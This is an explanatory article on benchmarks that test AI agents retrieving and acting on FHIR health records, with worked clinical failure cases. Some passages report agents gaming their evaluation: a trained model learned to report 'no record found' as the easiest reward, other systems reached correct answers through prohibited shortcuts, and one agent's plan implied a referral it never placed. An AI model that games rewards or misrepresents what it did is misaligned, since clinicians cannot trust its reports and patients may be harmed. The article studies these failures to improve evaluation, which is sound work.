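The agent has to follow the links to further pages until there are none left, because comparing the number of results received with the reported total is not a reliable check. In Google's FHIR service, the total is only an estimate until the last page, according to Google Cloud's *Implementing pagination and search totals with FHIR search*. MedAgentBench allows eight rounds, so the agent could fetch at most seven pages before it had to answer. Software that collects all the pages first would save the agent those rounds, though the model would still have to read a longer list.

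Developers can avoid much of this by giving the agent a tool that fetches the latest result in place of a general search. HL7 defines a standard operation, lastn, that returns the most recent result for each test. If two results have the same time, it returns both, whereas a search limited to one result would drop one of them. Such a tool takes some work to build but very little to run. It still misses any result filed under a code that the agent left out of its request.

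### What a sort instruction fixed in ART

Mantravadi and colleagues built ART around these failures and released it in January 2026. From 50,000 records of 695 patients, they picked cases likely to cause errors, such as several readings within two hours or a reading 23 to 25 hours old. Language models wrote varied instructions for these cases without changing the laboratory values, and clinicians checked a sample. The resulting 600 tasks are split evenly among finding a value, averaging values over 24 hours, and comparing a value with a threshold and acting on it.

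| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Find a value, original prompt | 42.5% | 54.5% |
| Find a value, prompt says to sort by date | 100% | 100% |
| Average over 24 hours | 28% | 64% |
| Threshold decision | 32% | 38% |

With one added instruction, both models went from failing about half of the retrieval tasks to failing none. They could evidently read a sorted list but had not requested one. The fix takes almost no effort, but it is safer to build it into a search tool than to put it in a prompt, because a model can overlook a prompt.

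These scores are out of date, since both models are from 2024. Mantravadi and colleagues also call the success rates "projected" without explaining how they projected them, so it is unclear whether the models completed all 600 tasks. The threshold scores are particularly hard to interpret. The tasks deliberately included ambiguous thresholds, and earlier failures had already been attributed in part to fixed cut-offs that did not fit the clinical context. Some decisions scored as wrong may therefore have been reasonable ones that used a different cut-off.

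Later agents do much better when the instruction states the threshold. The GPT-4.1 agent of Chen, Postelnik and colleagues at first ordered a follow-up test even for patients with normal potassium, because it misread which parts of the instruction depended on a low value. Once it had notes on its past mistakes, it completed every potassium task in the test.

### One missing reading in a 24-hour average

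Averages are harder because the agent has to find every reading in the window, and the result doesn't show whether one is missing. In an invented example, a ward raises a patient's evening insulin dose by 10 per cent if their average glucose over the past 24 hours is above 180 mg/dL. It is 09:00 on Tuesday, and the patient takes 20 units.

| Time on the ward | Glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:30 | 66 |
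| Monday 13:00 | 212 |
| Monday 18:00 | 221 |
| Monday 22:00 | 203 |
| Tuesday 06:00 | 183 |

The five readings add up to 885, so the average is 177 and the dose stays at 20 units. But the ward's clocks are one hour ahead of universal time, and the agent does not convert. It starts the window at 09:00 universal time, which is 10:00 on the ward, so the search misses Monday's 09:30 reading. The other four add up to 819, the average rises to 204.75, and the agent recommends 22 units.

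The missing reading, a glucose of 66, should have worried a clinician most because it is low, and more insulin could make the next low even lower. Even the correct average doesn't show this reading, so a sensible rule would also include the lowest value.

A calculator would not have helped, since the agent's arithmetic was right for the four readings it had. Calculators do fix arithmetic errors, and Chen, Postelnik and colleagues credit theirs with a large improvement on tasks that average vital signs. To catch the missing reading, software could recalculate the average with a window that starts an hour earlier, and refer the case to a clinician if the decision changes, as it does here. This takes one more search and would lead to some unnecessary referrals, because a reading just outside the window may be rightly excluded.

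### Later tests of similar work

Written instructions still help more recent models. In *M4Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents derive clinical values from records, a written procedure raised Claude Opus's average score over 28 tasks from 0.80 to 0.88, and Claude Sonnet's from 0.69 to 0.85. A much smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, scored about 0.09 with or without a procedure on the eight tasks it attempted. A procedure therefore seems to help a model that is already fairly capable, but it still leaves a good number of errors, unlike the sort instruction in ART.

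Scoring methods have improved too. Exact-match scoring, as in ART, gives full marks even when an agent's search finds the right answer by luck. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) logged every search and calculation, so they could also score how the agent reached its answer. They tested 16 systems on 750 cases built from real hospital records, with questions such as whether staff had followed a protocol or whether an event had occurred within a certain period. The systems answered between 65.3 and 76.1 per cent correctly. Excluding correct answers that relied on a prohibited shortcut lowered the scores by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and changed the ranking. For the worst-affected system, about one correct answer in five involved a shortcut.

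The systems could also answer that the record lacked the necessary data or that the case was medically ambiguous. All 16 were more likely to give a definite answer when they should have held back than to hold back when they should have given one. The first mistake is the same as treating an empty or partial list as a finding. The reference answers came from a group of language models, which the team calibrated against clinicians' judgements on a sample, so some of the measured errors may be errors in the reference answers. Such errors affect the overall accuracy more than the gap between the two scores.

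### Old data, old memory and old knowledge

A better search fixes only one kind of outdated information. In the warfarin example, the patient's data may be outdated because the INR is three weeks old, and a new search or blood test can fix that. But an agent that keeps notes between sessions may also have an outdated note from last month saying that the patient takes no other drugs, and the model may have learned its dosing advice from a guideline that has since changed. Finding the latest INR would not correct the note or the dosing advice.

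*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI assistants handle outdated memories in 400 everyday scenarios, none of them clinical. In one, a user mentions cycling to work and months later reports a broken leg; the assistant should then stop planning bike commutes, although the user never said they had stopped cycling. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded adequately in 55.2 per cent of tests. When the new information concerned the same fact as the old, such as a move to another city, it recognised the change in 92 per cent of cases when asked directly, but in only 30 per cent when the question was worded as if the old fact still held. A clinician who asks an agent to "continue the usual dose" makes the same kind of assumption. Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that looks for outdated notes whenever new information arrives and marks them. It raised GPT-4o-mini's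 score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent, but required extra processing for every update.

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of clinical guidelines and wrote TempoMed-Bench, a test of 721 multiple-choice questions about what had changed. GPT-5 chose the current advice in 70.7 per cent of cases and the outdated advice in 15.1 per cent. One set of search tools raised its accuracy on current advice by 5.6 percentage points, and another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure the team traced, the system had found the right guideline, but a web search had added other documents, and the team attributes the wrong answer mainly to conflict among these sources. A hospital could reduce such conflicts by giving the agent only the guideline versions it currently follows, but its staff would have to keep that collection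 up to date.

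## Searching only part of the chart: FHIR-AgentBench and PatientFlowSynth

Sorting results newest first helps only if the search includes the right records. In the warfarin example, agent B searched only one clinic's visits, so sorting could not have turned up the antibiotic prescription or the new INR. To measure how often agents miss such records, researchers need to know which records each question depends on. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) identifies these records for 2,931 questions about real patients from MIMIC-IV.

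The questions come from a collection that more than 200 healthcare professionals contributed to. Four out of five depend on two records or fewer, but one question depends on 2,257. About 24 per cent have an empty answer because no record matches, and the agent should say so. The average patient has about 9,000 records, or about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), which is too many to give the model at once.

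A model can miss relevant findings even when the whole chart fits in its context window. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) found that the best of ten models missed roughly half of the clinically relevant findings when summarising a synthetic patient's chart.

### Retrieval precision and recall

Lee and colleagues score the search separately from the answer. If R is the set of records that a question depends on and R̂ is the set that the agent retrieved, then

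precision = |R̂ ∩ R| / |R̂|

recall = |R̂ ∩ R| / |R|

Precision is the share of the retrieved records that the agent needed, and recall is the share of the needed records that it retrieved. Suppose a question depends on four potassium results, and the agent retrieves ten records, including three of those results. Its precision is 3/10, or 30 per cent, and its recall is 3/4, or 75 per cent. If it retrieved all 9,000 records in the chart, its recall would be 100 per cent and its precision 0.04 per cent.

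Recall matters more than precision for safety, because a model cannot use a record it never received, although it can ignore one it doesn't need. Surplus records still do some harm. When the agent had retrieved everything it needed, it answered correctly more often if precision was higher.

Recall is undefined when a question depends on no records, because the formula would divide by zero. In that case, Lee and colleagues give the agent 100 per cent for both precision and recall if it retrieved nothing. A broken search also retrieves nothing, so on about a quarter of the questions an agent can get full marks for precision, recall and the answer without having looked in the right place.

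### Results by agent design and by model

Lee and colleagues compared five agent designs. Some agents had only one chance to search, while others could search repeatedly. One design wrote its own FHIR queries, and the other four used a tool that fetches all of a patient's records of one type. Some could also run Python code on the results. These are the scores for o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model:

| Design | Precision | Recall | Right answers |
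|---|---|---|---|
| One search, own query | 46% | 43% | 25% |
| One search, fetching tool | 41% | 58% | 22% |
| One search, fetching tool, code | 41% | 58% | 33% |
| Repeated searches, fetching tool | 33% | 71% | 20% |
| Repeated searches, fetching tool, code | 35% | 68% | 50% |

Repeated searching without code found the largest share of the needed records (the highest recall) but gave the fewest right answers, because the model could rarely pick the answer out of those records. On questions about Observations, adding code raised the share of right answers from 0.7 to 36.8 per cent, although recall hardly changed. The choice of model mattered less. With the best design, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 scored between 44 and 47 per cent.

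Agents also answered some questions correctly by luck, which is easy when the question is yes-or-no. When o4-mini had one search, the fetching tool and code, it retrieved none of the medication records it needed and still got 10 per cent of the medication questions right.

Newer scores are somewhat higher. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) used 424 of the questions and measured 46.9 per cent for o4-mini, 51.9 for Gemini 3 Flash and 58.7 for GLM-5. They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for correct answers, which raised its score from 19.7 to 76.7 per cent. They trained and tested it on the same server, so part of what it learned was how that server stores data. A hospital with other conventions might have to repeat the training.

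Early in training, the model learned to answer that no record existed, which Knorr and colleagues call the easiest reward to get. Of the 424 questions, 110 have an empty answer, so an agent that always reported finding nothing would score 26 per cent, more than Qwen3-8B did before training. The model later learned to answer the other questions too, but anyone who trains an agent on final answers alone should check that it hasn't just learned to stop searching too early.

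Written instructions helped less. In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) had a model write short instructions based on its own failures and kept only those that passed a test on other cases. This raised gpt-oss-120b's score on FHIR-AgentBench from 51.5 to 58.2 per cent. Instructions learned on MedAgentBench lowered it to 47.2 per cent because the two benchmarks, though both use FHIR, require agents to call their tools differently. None of these scores comes from the current generation of frontier models, which would probably do better.

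### A respiratory rate under a local code

One of Lee and colleagues' questions asks when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 breaths per minute that day. The chart contains a reading of 21 at 02:00, so the answer is 2 a.m. An agent that wrote its own queries sent this search, shortened here:

```
GET /Observation?patient=XXX&code=9279-1&date=ge2133-12-31
```

The query had the right patient and day, and 9279-1 is the code for respiratory rate in LOINC, an international standard for naming tests and measurements. But the hospital's charting system had stored the reading under a local code, 220210, so the server returned an empty list. The agent then reported that no such observation existed that day.

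The agent's search established only that there was no reading under the code it had tried. A server returns the same empty list when nobody has measured the patient's breathing, and the list does not indicate that there is a second code to try. A clinician reading the agent's answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

A second search would have caught the error. Before reporting that something is missing, the agent could search for the same patient and day without a code, and software could list the name and code of each kind of observation found. "Respiratory Rate" would appear on that list. The agent needs the extra search only after an empty result, so it adds little work. A hospital could also keep a table that matches standard codes to local ones, but someone would have to maintain it.

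Names help an agent find the right code but are less reliable for counting. In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, an agent counted haemoglobin tests by name and got three instead of two, because a different record also contained the word. The results of matching by name also depend on who is asking. In *FHIRPath-QA*, where no model exceeded 42 per cent accuracy, models that fetched records first did better with clinicians' wording than with patients', probably because clinicians use the chart's terms.

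An agent can also search the wrong type of record. One question was how many times staff had recorded output from a patient's ostomy, a surgical opening that drains waste from the body, since 3 December. The agent retrieved 98 Procedure records, found no match and answered zero. The right answer was 68. The agent missed these measurements because the hospital stores them as Observations. This error is harder to notice, since the server returned plenty of records and the agent's code ran normally. To catch it, the second search would have to run after every answer of "none" or "zero" and cover other record types.

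### When one search cannot join a visit to a procedure

Another question asks whether a patient had an ultrasound of the superior vena cava, a large vein leading to the heart, during their first hospital visit. The visit dates are in an Encounter record, and the ultrasound is in a Procedure record that refers to it. The agent therefore has to find the first visit and then search for procedures linked to it, but this design allowed only one search. The agent retrieved the visits and correctly identified the first one, but could not run a second search for the procedures. It reported that it could not find the ultrasound, although the patient had had one.

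Lee and colleagues record the agent's answer as "Cannot determine / No", but those mean very different things to a clinician. "Cannot determine" would have been accurate, whereas by answering "no" the agent reports a finding about the patient from a search it never made. Software could block a "no" unless the agent has searched the type of record that would hold the evidence. This requires a list of where each kind of evidence is recorded, and the ostomy case shows that the list has to match the hospital's own recording habits.

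Letting the agent search more than once mostly solves the problem. On questions about procedures, recall rose from 70 per cent with one search to 99 per cent with several, and correct answers rose from 53 to 81 per cent for agents that could run code. More searches help only if the agent detects that it needs them. *EHR-RAG* (Cao, Chen and Guo, 2026) lets a model keep searching until it classifies its evidence as sufficient, but the paper tests this on predicting outcomes such as readmission, not on questions about the chart.

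### Charts that differ only in the evidence

An agent that correctly reports missing evidence may have searched well or badly, and its answer doesn't reveal which. Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PatientFlowSynth*, designed a benchmark to separate the two. The team works at Oracle Health AI, and its benchmark has 18,000 tasks about 225 synthetic patients. For each patient, the question stays the same while the team edits the chart. If the question is whether the patient received a vaccine at a certain visit, there are four versions:

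| Vaccination records for that visit | Correct label |
|---|---|
| One marked "completed" | Supported |
| One marked "not done" | Refuted |
| None that counts either way | Insufficient evidence |
| One of each | Conflicting evidence |

The wording never changes, so an agent cannot guess the label from the question. The difference between "refuted" and "insufficient evidence" matters in practice, because the first means somebody recorded that the patient did not get the vaccine, while the second means the patient may have received it elsewhere.

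Some tasks combine two claims and also ask whether both hold. One refuted claim is enough to refute the pair. If one claim is supported and the other has insufficient evidence, the pair has insufficient evidence.

An agent can establish a conflict by finding two opposing records, even if it misses others. The other labels also depend on which records are absent. For example, "supported" is wrong if the agent missed a "not done" record in the chart. Cuturrufo and colleagues therefore check whether the search was complete, and call this check a complete-search certificate. A search passes only if it covers the right patient, code, dates and visit, and a single server response contains every matching record.

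Their main measure, strict success, requires all of the following:

- the agent finishes the task
- every label is right
- the agent cites exactly one of the accepted sets of records, and had retrieved all of them
- every required search passes the completeness check

### How a failed search produced the right label

In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna answered questions about a patient's most recent "completed" visit. FHIR uses "completed" for a vaccination, but it marks a visit that has ended as "finished". An agent that copies "completed" from the question therefore searches for a status that no visit can have. Cuturrufo and colleagues ran 3,600 tasks twice, once with the ordinary wording and once with a note that FHIR uses "finished".

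The note raised strict success from 40.7 to 51.3 per cent. But in the 900 tasks where the correct label for the main claim was "insufficient evidence", the share of correct labels fell from 49.2 to 29.3 per cent. The search logs explain the fall:

| Runs where evidence was insufficient | Number | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note, visit not found | 239 | 235 (98%) |
| Without the note, visit found | 661 | 208 (31%) |
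| With the note, visit found | 900 | 264 (29%) |

When Luna failed to find the visit, it had no evidence to judge and answered "insufficient evidence". That happened to be the correct label for these charts, so Luna was right almost every time its search failed. With the note, Luna found every visit and had to judge the records, which it did about as badly as before. In the 661 tasks where it found the visit both with and without the note, the share of correct labels changed by only 1.4 percentage points, which could be chance.

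Cuturrufo and colleagues did this analysis afterwards and warn that it does not prove a cause, but 235 of 239 failed searches ended in the correct label, and it is hard to think of a better explanation. The pattern recurred in a second study with 48 new patients. Strict success rose from 37.8 to 48.9 per cent for Luna and from 35.9 to 80.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, while both models got worse at labelling missing evidence. A hospital that tested an agent only on patients with missing records could therefore mistake a broken search for caution. Pairing each such patient with one whose record does exist would expose the problem, though it would double the number of test cases.

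Luna judged the evidence poorly once it had found the visit, partly because it had not been told some of the benchmark's rules. One example is that a laboratory record marked "final" but containing no value counts as insufficient evidence. Cuturrufo and colleagues also edited the charts of 74 real patients from MIMIC-IV and tested both models with and without a full list of such rules. Luna labelled 1 of 148 missing-evidence cases correctly without the list and all 148 with it. The 29 per cent therefore reflects what the team had told the model as much as its ability to judge evidence.

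The rules seem reasonable. Two clinical reviewers received definitions and examples, then labeled 24 selected cases. One matched the benchmark's label on 22 cases and the other on all 24, and both matched it on all nine cases with insufficient evidence.

Incomplete rules can cause errors. One note listed the statuses that make a laboratory result usable, but not the requirement that the result also have a value. With that note, Luna wrongly labelled 15 of 32 missing-evidence cases "supported", up from 3 with an irrelevant note of the same length. Hospital staff would therefore have to write and test the full rules for every record type.

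Not every model needed the note about visits. It made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.8 (64.1 against 65.6 per cent) or Gemini 3.1 Pro (18.2 against 14.6 per cent). Qwen3.8-27B found the visit in 99 per cent of runs without the note, but its strict success rate was only about 9 per cent.

### Correct labels after a faulty search

Cuturrufo and colleagues describe one episode in which every label was correct and the run still failed. The task asks whether the chart contains a haemoglobin result from the most recent completed follow-up visit, and a completed flu vaccination on a given date. Three records matter:

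- the visit, marked "finished"
- a haemoglobin record linked to that visit, marked "final" but with no value and the reason "unknown"
- the vaccination, marked "completed" on the right date

The correct labels are "insufficient evidence" for the haemoglobin, "supported" for the vaccination and "insufficient evidence" for the two together. The agent gave all three. But it searched for haemoglobin without limiting the search to the visit or the date, so it also retrieved values from other visits, and it then cited only the vaccination.

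The answer doesn't show which visit the agent had in mind or whether it noticed the record without a value, so the agent may have reasoned correctly, or it may have missed that record and been lucky. With the same broad search on another chart, it could have reported a haemoglobin value from the wrong visit. Software could prevent this by automatically limiting the search to the visit the agent has identified, though the agent would then miss any result that staff had not linked to that visit.

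Still, this particular answer would not have harmed anyone, and one can object that such strict scoring punishes harmless differences. Some of the team's results support the objection. Neither of the two clinical reviewers cited the visit record in any of the 24 cases, so both would have failed the exact-citation rule every time. When Terra received the relevant records directly, along with the full rules, it labelled all 384 cases correctly but cited an accepted set of records in only 56, because it left out the visit record in the other 328. The completeness check also fails an agent that collects a long result page by page, even if it reads every page.

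Cuturrufo and colleagues rescored their runs under looser rules. In the main experiment, relaxing the exact-citation rule turned two failures into successes, one with the note and one without. Accepting results collected over several pages added no successes. Accepting searches that were worded differently but covered the same test and visit turned 1,301 failures into successes across the main experiment and its repeat. This change raised the benefit of the note in the main experiment from 10.6 to 17.7 percentage points.

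The objection is therefore right about the search rule, and strict success understates how often agents searched properly. The objection does not affect the fall from 49.2 to 29.3 per cent, which depends only on the labels. One reason not to relax the citation rule too far is that the looser version would let an agent support "insufficient evidence" by citing any unrelated laboratory record, because a check of that record alone would also find no evidence. Cuturrufo and colleagues recommend reporting searches, labels and citations separately, which avoids the need for a single definition of success.

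### Telling "not found" from "not there"

An agent could at least report why it has nothing to show. Kazemzadeh, Minaifar and colleagues (2026), in *EHRSummarizer*, propose attaching one of five status labels to each area of the record before a model summarises it. For allergies, the labels would mean:

| Status | Meaning for allergies |
|---|---|
| Present | The search found allergy records |
| Queried-empty | The search worked and found none |
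| Unavailable | The server does not provide allergy records |
| Error | The search failed or timed out |
| Not queried | The system was not set up to look for allergies |

In any of the last four cases, a summary that leaves out allergies could suggest that the patient has none. Only "queried-empty" gives any information about the patient, and even then staff may never have asked about allergies. Software can easily assign the labels from the server's responses, although clinicians would have more to read.

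Kazemzadeh and colleagues propose the labels but report no benchmark or clinical study that tests them. MedConnect365, a company with ties to the authors, funded the work, and a related commercial product is in development.

In the ultrasound case, a "not queried" label for procedures would have shown the clinician what was wrong. In the respiratory-rate case, the labels would not have helped. The label for Observations would have been "present" because the chart contained other measurements, and a label for that one search would have been "queried-empty". A useful label would have to include the search terms, for example "nothing under code 9279-1 on 31 December". The labels also depend on the server reporting its errors. Knorr and colleagues note that a single malformed search term can silently return an empty result, which software would then label "queried-empty".

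Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a related remedy in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*. They placed software between the agent and the record to retrieve every page of results, check that the results belong to the right patient and retry failed searches. They then planted five kinds of fault, including partial histories, in 100 FHIR-AgentBench questions. The software raised GPT-OSS-20B from 133 to 187 right answers out of 500, but an agent with only a written checklist reached 175. The software was not clearly better than the checklist for any of the four models tested, and it increased server requests for all four. It also doesn't look for evidence that the agent never requested, so it would not have found the respiratory rate.

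In another of Zhan and colleagues' tests, the same software replaced the server's detailed error messages with a generic one. Qwen3.5-9B then kept repeating invalid requests, and its successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. An "error" label should therefore include the server's original message, so the agent has a chance to correct its search.

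## Finding the evidence but not acting on it: PhysicianBench, WARD and RealICU

An agent that has found every relevant record still has to work out what the records mean for the patient and then act on its conclusion. Checking its searches cannot catch mistakes in these later steps. Three benchmarks from 2026 test these steps, one in specialist consultations, one in hospital care where results arrive over several days, and one in intensive care.

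### Specialist consultations in PhysicianBench

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) turns 100 real electronic consultations at Stanford into tasks for agents. In these consultations, a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies with advice. The team altered the records to protect privacy and loaded them onto a FHIR server. The agent receives a role, a date and a request, and can search the record, place orders and referrals, send messages and save a written plan. A task takes 27 tool calls on average, many more than MedAgentBench allows.

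The tasks contain 670 checkpoints in all. A checkpoint may require the agent to retrieve a result, interpret it, order a drug at the right dose, or write a plan without unsafe advice. Software checks the orders in the record, and a language model grades much of the reasoning and writing against a rubric. The agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46 per cent of the tasks in a single run and 28 per cent three times out of three. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with 32 and 18 per cent. Because of the all-or-nothing rule, these rates are lower than the agents' pass rates at individual checkpoints. With 6.7 checkpoints per task, an agent that passed each one 89 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would complete 46 per cent of the tasks. The strict rule is still reasonable for an agent that works unsupervised, because one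 dangerous element is enough to make a plan dangerous.

If GPT-5.5 had had a 46 per cent chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 10 per cent of them three times in a row. It evidently solves some tasks reliably and others only on some runs. A hospital that tested it once on each task could not tell which tasks it solves reliably.

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints by stage:

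| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | 10.0% | 10.0% | 12.4% |
| Clinical reasoning | 42.5% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Action execution | 19.4% | 17.4% | 18.8% |
| Documentation | 28.1% | 22.2% | 18.4% |

These are shares of each model's failures, so they depend on how many checkpoints of each kind the benchmark contains and don't measure how likely an agent is to fail at a particular stage. Still, about seven in eight failures occurred at checkpoints that tested something other than the search.

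In a closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, Liu and colleagues found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often, the agent's answer was broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes contradicted the chart. It said one patient was not taking a proton pump inhibitor, which reduces stomach acid, although the chart listed one, pantoprazole.

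GPT-5.5 made 42 tool calls per task, compared with 25 for Claude Opus 4.6, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the deeper search kept GPT-5.5 closer to the facts. But Kimi K2.6 made as many calls as GPT-5.5 and completed only 17 per cent of the tasks, so more searching helps only if the model uses what it finds.

In most of the action execution failures, the agent wrote the right action in its note but never placed the order. Liu and colleagues call this an "output gap". They consider the problem of turning decisions into orders largely independent of a model's ability, because action execution makes up a similar share of failures for every model. But GPT-5.5 had fewer failures of every kind than Claude Opus 4.6, so better models probably do leave fewer orders unplaced, even if the share stays similar.

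In June 2026, the newest model on the PhysicianBench leaderboard was GPT-5.5. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), which uses different tasks, gives a rough idea of what later models can do. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all six tasks with specific questions about health records, but only four of the eight in which it had to find data errors on its own across eight tables. There were few tasks, but the results suggest that even a much newer model does better when told what to look for.

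### A wrong diagnosis and a referral that nobody placed

One failed run in PhysicianBench concerns a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, a condition in which the body makes too little cortisol. In the primary form, Addison's disease, the adrenal glands are damaged. They usually also stop making aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt and blood pressure, and patients take fludrocortisone to replace it. In the secondary form, the glands lack a signal from the pituitary gland but still make aldosterone, so patients don't need fludrocortisone.

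The woman had the secondary form, which her doctors attributed to steroid eye drops and opioids. She was taking hydrocortisone to replace the cortisol. She messaged her clinic to report fatigue, unstable blood pressure, a fast heart rate and a poor appetite. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had to review her treatment, acting as an endocrinologist.

The agent searched thoroughly, making 44 tool calls. It found her diagnosis code, E27.40 (unspecified adrenal insufficiency), which was correct but didn't distinguish between the primary and secondary forms. It then found a telephone note, less than three weeks old, that described "known secondary adrenal insufficiency" and gave the cause. The agent called the note "very informative" but then wrote a plan for primary adrenal insufficiency.

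The agent based its diagnosis on a high level of renin, a hormone that rises when the body lacks aldosterone. It also cited sodium at the low end of normal and potassium at the high end. All three results fit Addison's disease, but the agent's searches had also returned an aldosterone level that was not low and a prescription for valsartan, a blood-pressure drug that raises renin. The agent therefore had both the documented diagnosis and another explanation for the high renin.

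The agent recommended fludrocortisone, which can raise blood pressure, lower potassium and overload the body with fluid. The patient already had high blood pressure, with readings up to 164/86. The run passed two of its six checkpoints, according to Liu and colleagues' project page.

Another checkpoint required the agent to refer her to cardiology with a ServiceRequest. The agent mentioned a cardiology referral in its plan but never created the request, so no cardiologist would learn of the patient. A colleague who reads the plan may assume that a referral is under way. A plan that left out cardiology might be safer, because a careful reader could notice the gap.

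Two details complicate this account. Liu and colleagues describe the referral as urgent, but the plan advises one only if her blood pressure remains poorly controlled after four to six weeks. The agent may have judged the case less urgent than they did, in which case it mistimed the escalation as well as failing to order the referral. The task also required the agent to include referrals in a plan and save the plan to a file, and only the general instructions mentioned the tools for placing orders.

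In a real electronic consultation, the specialist writes the advice and the primary care doctor acts on it. A referral that the agent only writes down can work the same way, but it fails if the doctor believes the agent has already placed it.

Software could attach to every plan a list of the orders and referrals the agent actually placed. The server already holds this information, so producing the list would take almost no effort. Automatically checking the plan's text against the list would require another model, which might also flag referrals that depend on a later event.

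A different check, which compares the agent's diagnosis with the one in the notes and asks a clinician to resolve any conflict, would have caught the wrong diagnosis. This would sometimes delay an agent that had rightly corrected an old mistake, but a new diagnosis that leads to a new long-term drug is worth reviewing anyway.

Training can reduce the rejected orders seen on MedAgentBench. Chen, Qi and colleagues trained an intermediate version of Cura 1T for that benchmark alone, using synthetic examples of such orders, and it scored 97.3 per cent, though part of the gain came from correcting a fault in the test set-up. An order that the agent never sends produces no error message, so someone has to look for it.

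### When an event happened and when its result became available

The adrenal patient's record stayed the same while the agent worked. In hospital, results keep arriving, and each one can change what staff should do next. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARD, a benchmark that tests whether models keep up with these changes. It reconstructs the care of 40 real patients, 35 of whom had cancer, over 95 hospital stays, with 240 checkpoints at moments such as the arrival of a scan or a decision about discharge. At each checkpoint, the model receives the record up to that moment and lists the key evidence, the patient's current state and the next actions. It also decides whether to investigate further, continue treatment, wait for a result or discharge the patient.

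The benchmark stores two times for each record. Clinical time is when the event happened, and available time is when clinicians could first use the information, much like the "effective" and "issued" times in FHIR. Suppose a doctor takes a biopsy on Monday and the laboratory reports cancer on Thursday. On Wednesday, a good answer describes the result as pending and recommends waiting for it before major surgery, but by Friday it should describe the cancer as confirmed and move on to treatment. If the benchmark released records by clinical time, the model would receive Thursday's report on Monday and could get credit for using a result that clinicians didn't have yet.

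### Scores for evidence, patient state and next actions

Ding and colleagues score most of the lists with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of items in the model's answer that match the reference answer, FP is the number of extra items, and FN is the number of missing ones. If the reference contains four next actions and the model proposes ten, two of which match, TP is 2, FP is 8 and FN is 2. Precision is 20 per cent, recall is 50 per cent and F1 is 4/14, or about 29 per cent.

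| | Recognising evidence | Patient state | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 12 models | 48.4% | 17.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 27.9% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 23.6% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.4% | 23.3% | 11.8% |
| Average of nine models on 50 checkpoints | – | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Average of three physicians on the same 50 | – | 28.2% | 35.0% |

Kimi K3 was the best at recognising evidence but only average at choosing actions. Ding and colleagues also examined whether models drew the right conclusions from records they had identified. Depending on the model, 74 to 91 per cent of the conclusions and critical actions linked to a recognised record were missing or wrong. For example, a model might list a pathology report as key evidence and then leave the cancer out of its description of the patient.

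These figures make the models look worse than they probably are. To recognise evidence, a model only has to pick records from a list, and software compares the record numbers with the reference. For the patient's state and the next actions, the model writes its answer in its own words, and another language model judges whether each item means the same as one in the reference. A partial match earns nothing. In one example from the judge's instructions, the reference is to continue chemotherapy after reviewing the blood count, kidney function, liver function and symptoms. An answer that mentions only the blood count is counted as both an extra item and a missing one. The 48 per cent for evidence and the 12 per cent for actions therefore cannot be compared directly.

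The reference answers are also long, with about 20 items on the patient's state per checkpoint, so a short, accurate summary would miss most of them. GPT-4o drafted the answers, and 20 physicians reviewed them. The totals were the same before and after the review, at 4,880 state items and 823 actions. The physicians may have corrected many items, but they probably added few that GPT-4o had overlooked.

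The physicians' scores help to separate the models' weaknesses from those of the scoring. Three physicians answered 50 of the checkpoints with the same information, form and scoring as the models. They averaged only 28.2 per cent for patient state and 35.0 per cent for next actions, so a low score doesn't mean that most of an answer is wrong. Strict scoring can explain why all the scores are low, but it doesn't easily explain why the physicians scored about twice as high as the models on patient state and more than twice as high on next actions.

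The best models come closer to the physicians. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same for patient state over all 240 checkpoints as the physicians did on their 50. For next actions, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 25.0 per cent, a little below the lowest-scoring physician's 27.4. The comparison is rough because the checkpoints differ, but the strongest models seem to lag further behind physicians in choosing what to do than in describing the patient.

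### Results treated as pending and surgery before the biopsy report

One WARD patient, a 48-year-old woman, had needle samples taken from her thyroid and a lymph node. One report showed thyroid cancer and the other no cancer. By the checkpoint, both reports were in the record and surgeons had already operated. Qwen3-14B restated both results correctly. It then listed "Awaiting cytopathology results" as an obstacle to treatment, citing the same two reports, and required the results before surgery could go ahead.

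The data were up to date and the model had read them, but its assessment of the patient was several steps out of date. Software could catch this error with a simple check for results that the agent describes as pending but that are already in the record. The check works only if the agent cites the record, as Qwen3-14B did here.

Qwen3-14B is a small model that gave valid answers at only 83 of the 240 checkpoints, so a stronger model might not make such an obvious mistake. But stronger models do have trouble with pending results. At the 31 checkpoints where the right decision was to wait for a pending result, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to wait 29 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 74 per cent.

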